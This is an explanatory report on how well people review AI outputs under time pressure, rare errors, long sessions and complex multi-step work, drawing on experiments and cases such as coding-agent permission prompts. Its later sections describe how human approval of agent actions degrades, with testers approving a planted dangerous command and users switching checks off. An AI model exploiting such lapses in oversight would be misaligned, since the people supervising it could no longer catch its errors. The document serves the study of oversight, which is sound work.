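At work, the effect of a missed deadline depends on what the software does with unreviewed outputs. If it leaves unconfirmed fields blank in the insurer's database, a missed deadline causes delay. If it saves the AI's figure anyway, missing the deadline has the same effect as accepting the figure, so a careful checker who misses the deadline lets through as many errors as one who never looked.

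*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports no effect of time limits on decisions to attack in simulated drone strikes. In the experiment, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels had 4 or 15 seconds to decide before the next case began, and worked both with and without AI recommendations. They attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of those that posed a moral dilemma.

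The shorter limit did make participants feel slightly less responsible, lowering their average rating from 73.3 to 70.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. AI support lowered it more, from 75.2 to 69.1. Salatino and colleagues think the effect of time pressure supports the idea that hurried people rely too much on automation. But they did not measure how often participants accepted wrong recommendations, and a person can feel less responsible for a decision without deciding any differently. They describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft that provides more direct evidence. People managing uncrewed vehicles with automated advice detected fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

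### Whether the reviewer answers first

Experiments disagree partly because some have people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation and others show it first. Swaroop and colleagues found that timers raised the share of poor recommendations participants adopted from 41% to 59% when the recommendation came first, but only from 36% to 44% when participants answered each puzzle before seeing it. People who have already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's, while those who see the AI's answer first tend to start from it and adjust, and may stop adjusting too soon when time is short. Rastogi and colleagues found that people moved further from a wrong starting point when they had more time.

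Two sets of experiments on visual search also suggest that a person's own inspection should come first. In a luggage-screening task, Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. When the automated advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit harmed performance whether or not people had the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit harmed only those working without the aid. Rieger and Manzey then studied a simulated medical search in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. According to Hua and colleagues, a highly reliable aid again offset the harm from time pressure, but people with the aid searched the images less when they were hurried. Their results held up because the aid was good, but their search would also have been less thorough if the aid had made an unusual error.

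The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the review is shortened. Swaroop and colleagues summarise work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and could then revise. Shortening the first look did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, while shortening the time to revise usually reduced it, presumably because keeping an answer is quicker than reconsidering it. In the face experiment, people had a short first look but unlimited time to revise. If they had also had only two seconds to revise, they might have switched less often and kept more of their own mistakes.

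The insurer's clerk is in the less favourable position because the AI fills in the revenue field before the clerk opens the report. The clerk therefore sees the recommendation first, as in the part of Swaroop's experiment where overreliance rose most. Asking the clerk to find every figure independently would let them compare their own figures with the AI's, but it would also use up much of the time the AI was meant to save.

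### Why AI help is often worth most when time is short

Time pressure also harms people who work without AI, often more than it harms people who work with it. The table compares accuracy with more time and with less. The figures for faces without AI come from the reported averages, and the puzzle scores include half credit for a second-best medicine.

| Task | AI's own record | Accuracy without AI, more time → less time | Accuracy with AI, more time → less time |
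|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 10 → 2 seconds (Hua and colleagues) | 92.3% right | 67.6% → 62.8% | 79.8% → 77.6% |
| Alien puzzles, no timers → timers, advice first (Swaroop and colleagues) | 60% best, 20% second-best | 66% → 51% | 77% → 74% |
| Reasoning problems, no limit → 30 seconds (Shaw and Nave) | About half right | 46.9% → 32.6% | 51.9% → 38.9% |

For the faces and the alien puzzles, the AI offset much of the effect of time pressure. It added 11 points to accuracy on the puzzles when people had no timers and 23 points when they did. For faces, the gain grew from about 12 points to about 15 under time pressure. The chatbot that was wrong about half the time gave hardly any protection on average, although people also chose not to consult it for many of the problems. The pathologists' results point the same way as the face and puzzle results. Under the countdown, their average error rose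 from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone and from 11.7 to 12.2 with the AI, but the difference between the two rises was not significant.

When the AI's recommendation was shown first, participants took an average of 41 seconds per puzzle under time pressure and 76 seconds without it. At those rates, a person under time pressure would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes instead of 12, but would lose about 8 points instead of 4 to wrong or second-best choices. That might be a good exchange for a doctor with a crowded waiting room, but it could be a very bad one for an insurer whose missed errors each take 600 minutes to fix.

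These figures also show how overreliance can rise sharply while accuracy barely changes. Only 40% of the recommendations were poor, so adopting 18 percentage points more of them affects about 7 puzzles in 100. Even if people would otherwise have found the best medicine every time, accuracy would fall by only about 5 points, because half of the poor recommendations still earn half credit. It actually fell by 3 points. The better the system, the less overall accuracy changes when people treat its errors differently. In the face experiment, participants switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to its wrong one 138 times. If the number of harmful switches had doubled, overall accuracy would have dropped by only 1.4 points.

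The AI advising the pathologists was less reliable. Judged by the 25% cut-off, its advice turned 29 wrong assessments into right ones and 38 right ones into wrong ones, even though the pathologists' estimates moved closer to the truth on average. Relying more on an AI helps when it is usually right in the cases where it and the reviewer disagree. High average accuracy does not guarantee this, because most of the AI's correct answers may be ones the reviewer would have found anyway.

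Earlier research on automation also found that the effect of time pressure depends on the quality of the aid. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants used an automated aid to look for targets in a simulated drone task. Hurried participants relied on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and harmed them when it was not. The experiment continued research that Stephen Rice and colleagues began in 2008. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 claim by Rice and Keller that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried people followed it and did as well or better.

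If so, a deadline can correct underreliance, but Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit in luggage screening. Time pressure never improved overall performance there, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Hua's participants also scored well below their system's 92.3% at every time limit, because they overruled many of its correct answers and accepted some of its errors. Later papers cite the luggage study for opposing points. Rosbach and colleagues list it as evidence that hurried people rely less on automation, while Salatino and colleagues stress how many wrong recommendations its participants accepted.

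The two sets of results can both be right. A deadline helps if it mainly stops people from second-guessing good advice, but not if they keep overruling the system while their own judgement gets worse. The effect therefore depends on how people behaved before the deadline was imposed and on how reliable the system is.

Matching the system's accuracy is a poor target for a reviewer whose job is to stop its rare mistakes. A participant in the face experiment who copied every answer from the system would have scored 92.3% and caught none of its errors.

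### A countdown is not a quota

Researchers use countdowns because they are easy to control, but few reviewers work with one. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, and suggest this as one reason their countdown did not increase the number of reversals. Passport officers may have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller, which covers much more than comparing two faces. Laboratory limits can also be less severe than they look. People typically take 5 or 6 seconds to compare a pair of faces when there is no limit, so the ten-second condition hardly restricted them, and Hua's main comparison is between ample time and too little.

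A quota lets people decide where to spend their time. A clerk who must finish 200 fields by the evening can confirm most of them in a few seconds and spend five minutes on one that looks wrong. A ten-second countdown would prevent the longer check but not affect the quick ones. This should make a quota less harmful than a countdown if the clerk can tell which fields need attention, but often they cannot. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people spent almost exactly as long on correct figures as on wrong ones.

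A quota can also cause harm that a countdown cannot, because a slow check early in the day leaves less time for every later one. A clerk who has fallen behind may start skipping checks. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which a limit on the whole task harmed performance more than a strict limit on each item, and they propose testing face matching with a limit on the full set, such as ten minutes. In a study of missile-strike planning, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tightened the time requirements only towards the end of the mission. Participants then used the automation more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how participants solved the problem.

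Time pressure may affect people's work even after it ends. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the recommendation was shown first, people adopted 56% of the poor recommendations in the timed blocks and 51% in the untimed ones, a difference that was not significant. People who had already worked with a timer kept up much the same pace without it. To avoid this carry-over, the researchers had each person in the second experiment work either with timers or without them throughout. The carry-over lasted only minutes in a laboratory, but if something similar happens in an office, a clerk who learned to confirm fields quickly during the busy reporting season may still do so in a quiet month.

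## What happens when the queue is long and errors are rare?

A reporting season ends after a few weeks, and the clerk's deadlines end with it. But a queue can also grow permanently, because an AI system produces more each month while the insurer employs the same number of clerks. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit on such work as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time a reviewer needs to check one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis. As arithmetic it is hard to dispute. The uncertain parts are how long a proper check takes and what reviewers do when they run short of time.

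Suppose a proper check takes two minutes and the clerk has 400 minutes a day, enough for 200 fields. If the AI's output triples to 600 fields and nobody hires a second clerk, the clerk can check 200 fields properly and confirm the other 400 without reading them, or spend 40 seconds on each field, a third of the time a proper check takes.

Whether to check every field briefly or fewer fields for longer depends on how quickly a check finds errors. Under Lijo's search formula, if an error takes one minute to find on average, a two-minute check finds 86% of errors and a 40-second check finds 49%. Checking a third of the fields for two minutes each finds only 29% of all errors, so it is better to spend 40 seconds on every field. But the formula assumes that the first seconds of a check are the most productive. If the clerk needs 45 seconds just to open the annual report and reach the income statement,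 a 40-second check will catch only figures that look odd, and the clerk does better to check fewer fields for longer.

Patent offices provide some evidence of what happens. Naito cites research finding that when promotions reduced the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. In software, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the volume of code produced by AI quickly exceeds what people can oversee thoroughly.

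Hiring helps for less time than one might expect if the workload grows at a compound rate. At 30% a year, the workload doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 2.6 years, which cancels out a doubling of the staff. Naito's argument applies where anyone can submit work, as at a patent office or a scientific journal. The number of scans at a hospital depends on how many patients it has, so its staff may be able to keep up.

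### Fewer errors per output, more errors in total

The number of errors that get past the reviewer is

V × p × (1 − d)

where p is again the chance that an output is wrong, and d is the share of errors that the reviewer detects. This number can rise while p falls. Suppose the insurer's new AI system produces three times as many fields as the old one and is also twice as accurate.

| | Old system | New system |
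|---|---|---|
| Fields per day | 200 | 600 |
| Time per field | 2 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Error rate (p) | 5% | 2.5% |
| Errors per day | 10 | 15 |
| Share detected (d) | 86% | 49% |
| Errors corrected | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Errors left in the database | 1.4 | 7.7 |

The clerk corrects fewer errors each day than before, while more than five times as many errors reach the database. As Naito points out, institutions respond to the errors they find. A manager who sees a more accurate system and fewer corrections might reasonably conclude that the clerk could take on still more fields. Undetected errors would stay at their old level only if the new system's error rate fell to about 0.44%, less than a tenth of the old rate.

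In this example d depends only on the time available, but in practice it also depends on attention. Attention can weaken during a long session, when errors are rare, or when the same request keeps appearing. Psychologists have studied these effects separately, mostly in tasks other than reviewing AI outputs.

### Attention over a long session

People keeping watch detect fewer signals as time passes, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour.

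The signals in Mackworth's experiments disappeared immediately, as did those in much of the later research. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with screening, where the image stays in place until the expert moves on. A clerk whose attention drifts can likewise look at the figure again, but someone watching an AI system work in real time may not get that chance. The classic finding therefore applies more directly to live monitoring than to a queue of finished outputs.

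Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, studied a task closer to review. They had 47 participants read 50 short biographies and choose the subject's occupation from five options, with an AI model's prediction shown above the text. One prediction in every block of five was wrong. Among participants who did all 50 in one sitting, the trend line for accepting the wrong prediction rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. The time spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Practice could explain the faster work, but it should not make people accept more errors. Errors had not become rarer either, since every block contained one.

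Experiments on AI advice often give people 20 to 50 tasks in a row, which may itself make them complacent. If so, the results would overstate how much a doctor relies on an AI that they consult twice a day. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had some participants do five biographies at a time, with at least an hour between sessions. In a block-by-block analysis, these participants accepted more wrong predictions than those who worked straight through, but the researchers found no significant difference when they compared each person's overall score.

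The objection remains unproven, partly because the test was weak. It had only 47 people in four groups, and those with short sessions complained about having so many of them, so the breaks may not have made the work less tiresome. Overreliance can also occur in a short series. People in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues accepted many wrong figures in a set of only ten tables. Even an effect that appeared only in long series would matter for a clerk with 600 similar fields to confirm.

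### When errors hardly ever appear

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. Unlike people in vigilance experiments, they could look for as long as they wanted.

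The effect seems to occur because people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they say that a target is present. Both changes are usually sensible. When targets are rare, for example, it is reasonable to assume that an ambiguous sign is not a target.

Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them slowly enough that cancer appeared in only about 1% of all the scans in the queue. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where the cancer rate was 50%, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

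A clinic differs from a laboratory in other ways, so rarity may not account for the whole gap. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the gap, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. The radiologists also raised somewhat fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), as expected if they had become less ready to object. Their d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, which suggests that they may also have been worse at telling the images apart in the clinic, though with only 50 cancers the difference could be due to chance.

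Reviewers can be more likely to miss a rare kind of error even when errors in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A clerk may therefore reliably catch figures from the wrong column, which are common, but overlook a figure in the wrong currency, which turns up twice a year.

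Adding reviewers does not always reduce missed errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments on people who label data used to train AI. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but it increased them in one condition, where 10% of items were targets and individuals already missed more than half of those targets. A majority vote of three independent reviewers misses about 22% of errors if each reviewer misses 30%, but about 65% if each misses 60%.

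The prevalence effect cancels part of the benefit of a more accurate AI system, but it does not by itself make the system worse. At Wolfe's rates, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images when half the images contain one, and 3 when 1% do. They miss a much larger share of the rare targets, but fewer in total. If the number of outputs also grows, the additional missed errors can cancel the rest of the benefit.

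Evidence on people who search with a computer aid is less consistent. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found no prevalence effect when people used an aid to look for a range of targets, although they missed many cancers when the aid was wrong. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) asked 152 non-experts to search mammograms, 10% of which contained a simulated cancer. People missed more cancers when the aid failed to flag them, and the difference was larger when the aid displayed a verdict on every image than when it marked only suspicious ones. The share of cancers stayed the same throughout, so the experiment measured reliance on the aid and not the effect of rarity.

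The rare target in such experiments is a cancer, whereas the clerk is looking for a mistake by the AI. Few of the images in Patterson and Kunar's work contained cancer, yet the aid was wrong about a third of the images. It is plausible that people also miss a larger share of an AI's mistakes when it makes fewer of them, but this is an inference from similar work.

### The same warning again

People may also respond less to a signal because they have seen it many times, which psychologists call habituation. Hospitals have long had what looks like this problem. Their software warns doctors about drug interactions and reminds them of vaccinations. Doctors override between 49% and 96% of these alerts, and the usual explanation is "alert fatigue".

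*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may tire of an alert as it becomes familiar, or they may receive so many uninformative alerts that they cannot pick out the useful ones. The researchers examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years.

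The records fit the second explanation better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference. When the clinics introduced six new reminders, acceptance did not steadily decline over the following months, as it would have if clinicians were becoming habituated. But Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to an alert about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so habituation may occur with some alerts.

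These comparisons are between clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Not every dismissed reminder is a mistake, either. A doctor whose patient refused a flu vaccine last month has good reason to ignore the next prompt. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

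The reminders came from fixed rules about age, sex and diagnosis, not from modern AI. If the result also holds for AI, an insurer that wants the clerk to notice doubtful fields should worry more about how many field warnings are pointless than about the total number of fields.

### Approving an agent's actions

A quick click in a clinic dismisses a warning, whereas with an AI agent it usually lets the system go ahead. AI agents carry out tasks in steps, such as editing files and running commands. Coding agents have commonly asked for permission before any step that could do damage, and their developers now publish figures on how people respond to these requests.

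Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they do not approve everything. But they may reject a perfectly safe plan because it isn't what they want.

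Most commands are harmless, so an approval rate of 97% does not show carelessness. If 99% of them were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes a sample of 10,000 actions by the company's agent Codex, of which 720 would have interrupted the user to ask for permission. An automatic reviewer blocked seven of the 720. If those were the only ones worth stopping, a person approving requests by hand would be looking for one bad request in about 100. Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets when targets were that rare. Reviewing all 720 requests at 30 seconds each would take six hours.

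Researchers can directly measure how carefully people review requests only by planting one that they ought to refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

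This is the most direct published evidence that people approve an AI's actions less carefully as a session goes on. However, the testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not destroy anything of their own, and developers might read more closely when something of their own is at risk. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts with its own automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different testers, not the same tester early and late in a session. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester had worked longer, seen more requests of the same kind and met no danger, and any of these could have reduced their attention.

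Fatigue also cannot be the main reason for the low overall figure, because 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Many presumably either did not read it or did not recognise the danger.

Real incidents suggest that the prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

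Many users respond by turning permission prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully.

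*Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving rather than growing trust. Fewer manual approvals do not always mean less oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have used their limited attention to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking each step.

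### Reviews that last seconds

A reported case from health insurance shows how little time a review can take when the queue is long. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected over 300,000 payment claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system flagged claims for tests and treatments that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

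Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would have taken 25,000 hours, the full working time of about 75 doctors for the two months. Staffing for 100 hours makes sense only if nobody expects the doctors to read the files. Some of the denials may still have been correct, since a simple rule can correctly identify a simple mismatch.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, and that the review took place after treatment and so could not deny anyone care. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed parts of one proposed class action and let others proceed, without deciding whether the patients' account of the reviews was true.

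The second case has much graver consequences and rests on anonymous testimony. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six intelligence officers, who said the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the report, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

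The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. In November 2024 a United Nations special committee criticised Israel's use of AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight.

If the officers' account is accurate, more time alone would not have made the check effective. An officer who confirms that a target is male can catch the system marking a woman by mistake, but not marking the wrong man, however long the check takes.

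## Why are complex, multi-step outputs harder to check?

The clerk can check a revenue figure by comparing it with one line of an annual report. Suppose the insurer has an AI agent write a whole credit report on the same company that ends by recommending cover for up to €2 million of its unpaid bills. The agent reaches that limit in twenty steps. It extracts revenue, profit and debt for two years, converts currencies, calculates ratios, compares them with similar companies' ratios and applies the insurer's rules. No document contains the right limit, so the clerk can only judge the recommendation by checking the steps behind it.

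### What makes an output complex to verify

The verification complexity of an output is how hard it is to tell whether the output is right. It grows with the number of facts a reviewer has to look up, how much those facts depend on one another, and how much the reviewer has to keep in mind at once. In *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023) divide the complexity of tasks in general in a similar way, following Robert Wood, who counted the distinct pieces of information a task requires, the steps it takes, and any changes in either over time. A credit report would become complex in this last sense if the company published new results while the clerk was still checking the old ones.

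When steps depend on each other, a mistake in one can spoil later steps that contain no mistake of their own. Suppose the agent again enters €391.2 million, the 2024 figure, as revenue for 2025. It then calculates growth of 0% instead of 5.5%, classes the company as stagnant and recommends a lower limit. A clerk who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong with it. But dependence can also expose a mistake. If the report shows both years side by side, the clerk may find it odd that the company had exactly the same revenue twice.

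The clerk also has to carry information from one step to another. A ratio in step 15 may be right only if the debt in step 4 covers the whole group, so the clerk must remember what step 4 included or go back and look. When each output is a single field, they can forget each figure as soon as they have confirmed it.

*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026), a commentary on the use of AI in research, describes several ways claims can depend on each other. In a chain, each claim rests on the one before, so the effects of a correction are fairly easy to trace. In a mesh, changing one assumption may mean reconsidering several connected claims. In a ring, claims support each other in a circle, so their agreement is not independent evidence that any of them is true.

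The length of an output is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. A brief answer may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while an expert may quickly assess a long summary of familiar material. An insurer that gave its clerks two minutes per page to check reports would allow far too little time for some and too much for others.

### How errors survive in a long chain

Suppose that each of the twenty steps has a 5% chance of being wrong, that errors occur independently, and that any wrong step spoils the recommendation. Without review, the chance that the report contains at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Now suppose the clerk checks every step and catches 95% of the errors. Each step then has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance of still being wrong, and the chance that the report is still wrong is

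1 − (1 − 0.0025)²⁰ = 4.9%

After this very careful review, the report is about as likely to be wrong as a single unchecked figure. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of care.

| Share of errors caught at each step | Single figure still wrong | Twenty-step report still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 64% |
| 77% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 4.9% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 1.0% |

In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught roughly 77% of wrong-year and wrong-category figures. For the report to be as safe as a single figure checked by someone who catches 95% of errors, the clerk would have to catch 99.75% of errors at each step, missing one in 400 instead of one in 20.

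Time pressure makes this harder. At two minutes a step, the whole report takes 40 minutes to check. A clerk who has only ten minutes can spend 30 seconds on each step. Under Lijo's search formula, if an error takes one minute to find on average, the clerk will catch 39% of errors at each step, and 46% of the reports will still be wrong.

Real errors vary more than this calculation assumes. Some, such as a wrong number of employees, have no effect on the recommendation. Others occur together, as when the agent opens the accounts of a company with a similar name and gets a dozen figures wrong. One good check can then expose them all. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the clerk is as alert at step 20 as at step 1, which is unlikely late in a long queue. The true percentages could be higher or lower, but a conclusion that depends on twenty things being right will usually need a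 more careful reviewer than a conclusion that depends on one.

### Does complexity make people rely on the machine more?

Many human factors researchers believed that automation bias occurred only when people had to do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, tested this view against earlier experiments. They screened 890 papers, kept 40, and rated how complex the machine's output was to verify in each task. Automation bias also appeared when people had only one task, typically when they were diagnosing a problem and the output was complex to verify. Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing cognitive load as a remedy.

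The experiments being compared differed in many ways besides complexity. Only six of the 40 papers came from health care, and few reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a group without automation. A more direct test would keep the task the same and vary only its complexity.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, ran such a test with 120 Australian medical students, who each prescribed medicines for nine imaginary patients. A simple case contained six pieces of information, including three medicines to prescribe, and a complex one contained 17, including eight medicines. In every case, one medicine was unsafe for that patient. During some simple cases, students were interrupted and had to find and remember three facts to calculate a dose.

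The prescribing software gave correct warnings in some cases and no warnings in others. In the rest, it warned about a safe medicine instead of the unsafe one. The researchers told students that the warnings were occasionally wrong and to always check them against a built-in drug reference.

| | Unsafe medicine missed, no warnings | Unsafe medicine missed, wrong warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple case | 46% | 79% |
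| Simple case with interruption | 55% | 79% |
| Complex case | 48% | 75% |

Wrong warnings did great harm, but neither complexity nor interruptions significantly affected how often students missed the unsafe medicine or made them significantly more likely to obey a false warning.

This result does not fit easily with Lyell and Coiera's review. One possible reason is that students missed so many errors in the simple cases that they had little room to do worse in the complex ones. The complex cases also mainly added more medicines and facts to compare, rather than a long chain of steps that each depended on the previous answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about long lists than about reports like the clerk's.

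The students found the complex cases more demanding. In a second analysis, published in 2018, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera examined whether high load had caused the errors. According to the summary in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), students who missed the unsafe medicine had instead experienced significantly lower load than those who caught it.

Checking is hard work, so the students who did less of it probably had an easier time. If so, a manager should not take low workload ratings as a sign that reviewers are coping, because the reviewers may have stopped checking. Lyell and Coiera's advice to reduce load could still be sound, as long as the load falls because checks have become easier.

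The 2019 paper is a third analysis of the experiment, based on records of when students opened the drug reference. Students who used the reference spent 34% of their time reading it in simple cases, but only 20% in complex ones. The median simple case took 2 minutes 45 seconds, and the median complex case took 5 minutes 25 seconds. This gives a rough estimate of 55 seconds of reading in a simple case and 63 seconds in a complex one, or about 18 and 8 seconds per medicine.

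Students were about as likely to open the page on the unsafe medicine in complex cases as in simple ones, which may help explain why complexity had so little effect on errors. But when the warning was wrong, 46% of students missed the error despite opening the reference that would have revealed it. The clerk makes a similar mistake when they open the right table but read the wrong column.

Other experiments on complexity also have conflicting results. Salimzadeh and colleagues examined 127 articles on people making decisions with AI and found that few had considered complexity. Among those few, Bansal and colleagues found that people and AI did worse together when each case had more features, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that having more features also made it harder for people to detect errors. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that complexity did not affect performance, because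 participants learned as they went along.

In a later experiment, *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) asked people to find the best plan for a trip, given a budget, a travel time and a means of transport. When tasks were complex and uncertain, people relied more on the AI but were worse at relying on it appropriately, which means accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Their trust in the AI did not change, so perhaps they relied on it more because they had nothing else to go on.

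### Checking the work of an AI agent

An AI agent usually shows a trace, a record of the steps it took. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well people find errors using these traces. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that browses the web and writes code. It displays its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents.

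In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could correct the agent as it worked. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to add a pizza to an online shopping cart and in five of ten attempts to collect a website's tuna appetisers. It was wrong in ten of 12 attempts at the hardest task, which was to work out how much a family with two young children would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year.

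The aquarium calculation is easy, but the answer depends on several small choices. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. One happened to be watching at the time, and the agent had prompted the other. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

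One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes but thought that was good enough, so not every wrong result was an oversight. But many participants found the agent's trace long and repetitive, and some hardly looked at it unless the final answer seemed odd. Participants also wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, and one said it was hard to go back to a step after missing it.

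Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants detected 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification, but they took almost nine minutes per answer with the specification and six and a half with each of the others. Each display came with different questions, so easier questions may explain some of the gap.

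For the last study, the researchers redesigned the display to combine the specification with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the redesigned one for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

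| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when detecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants accepted two more right answers. They detected the same number of wrong answers as before. They detected these 15% faster, but with so few cases, this could be due to chance.

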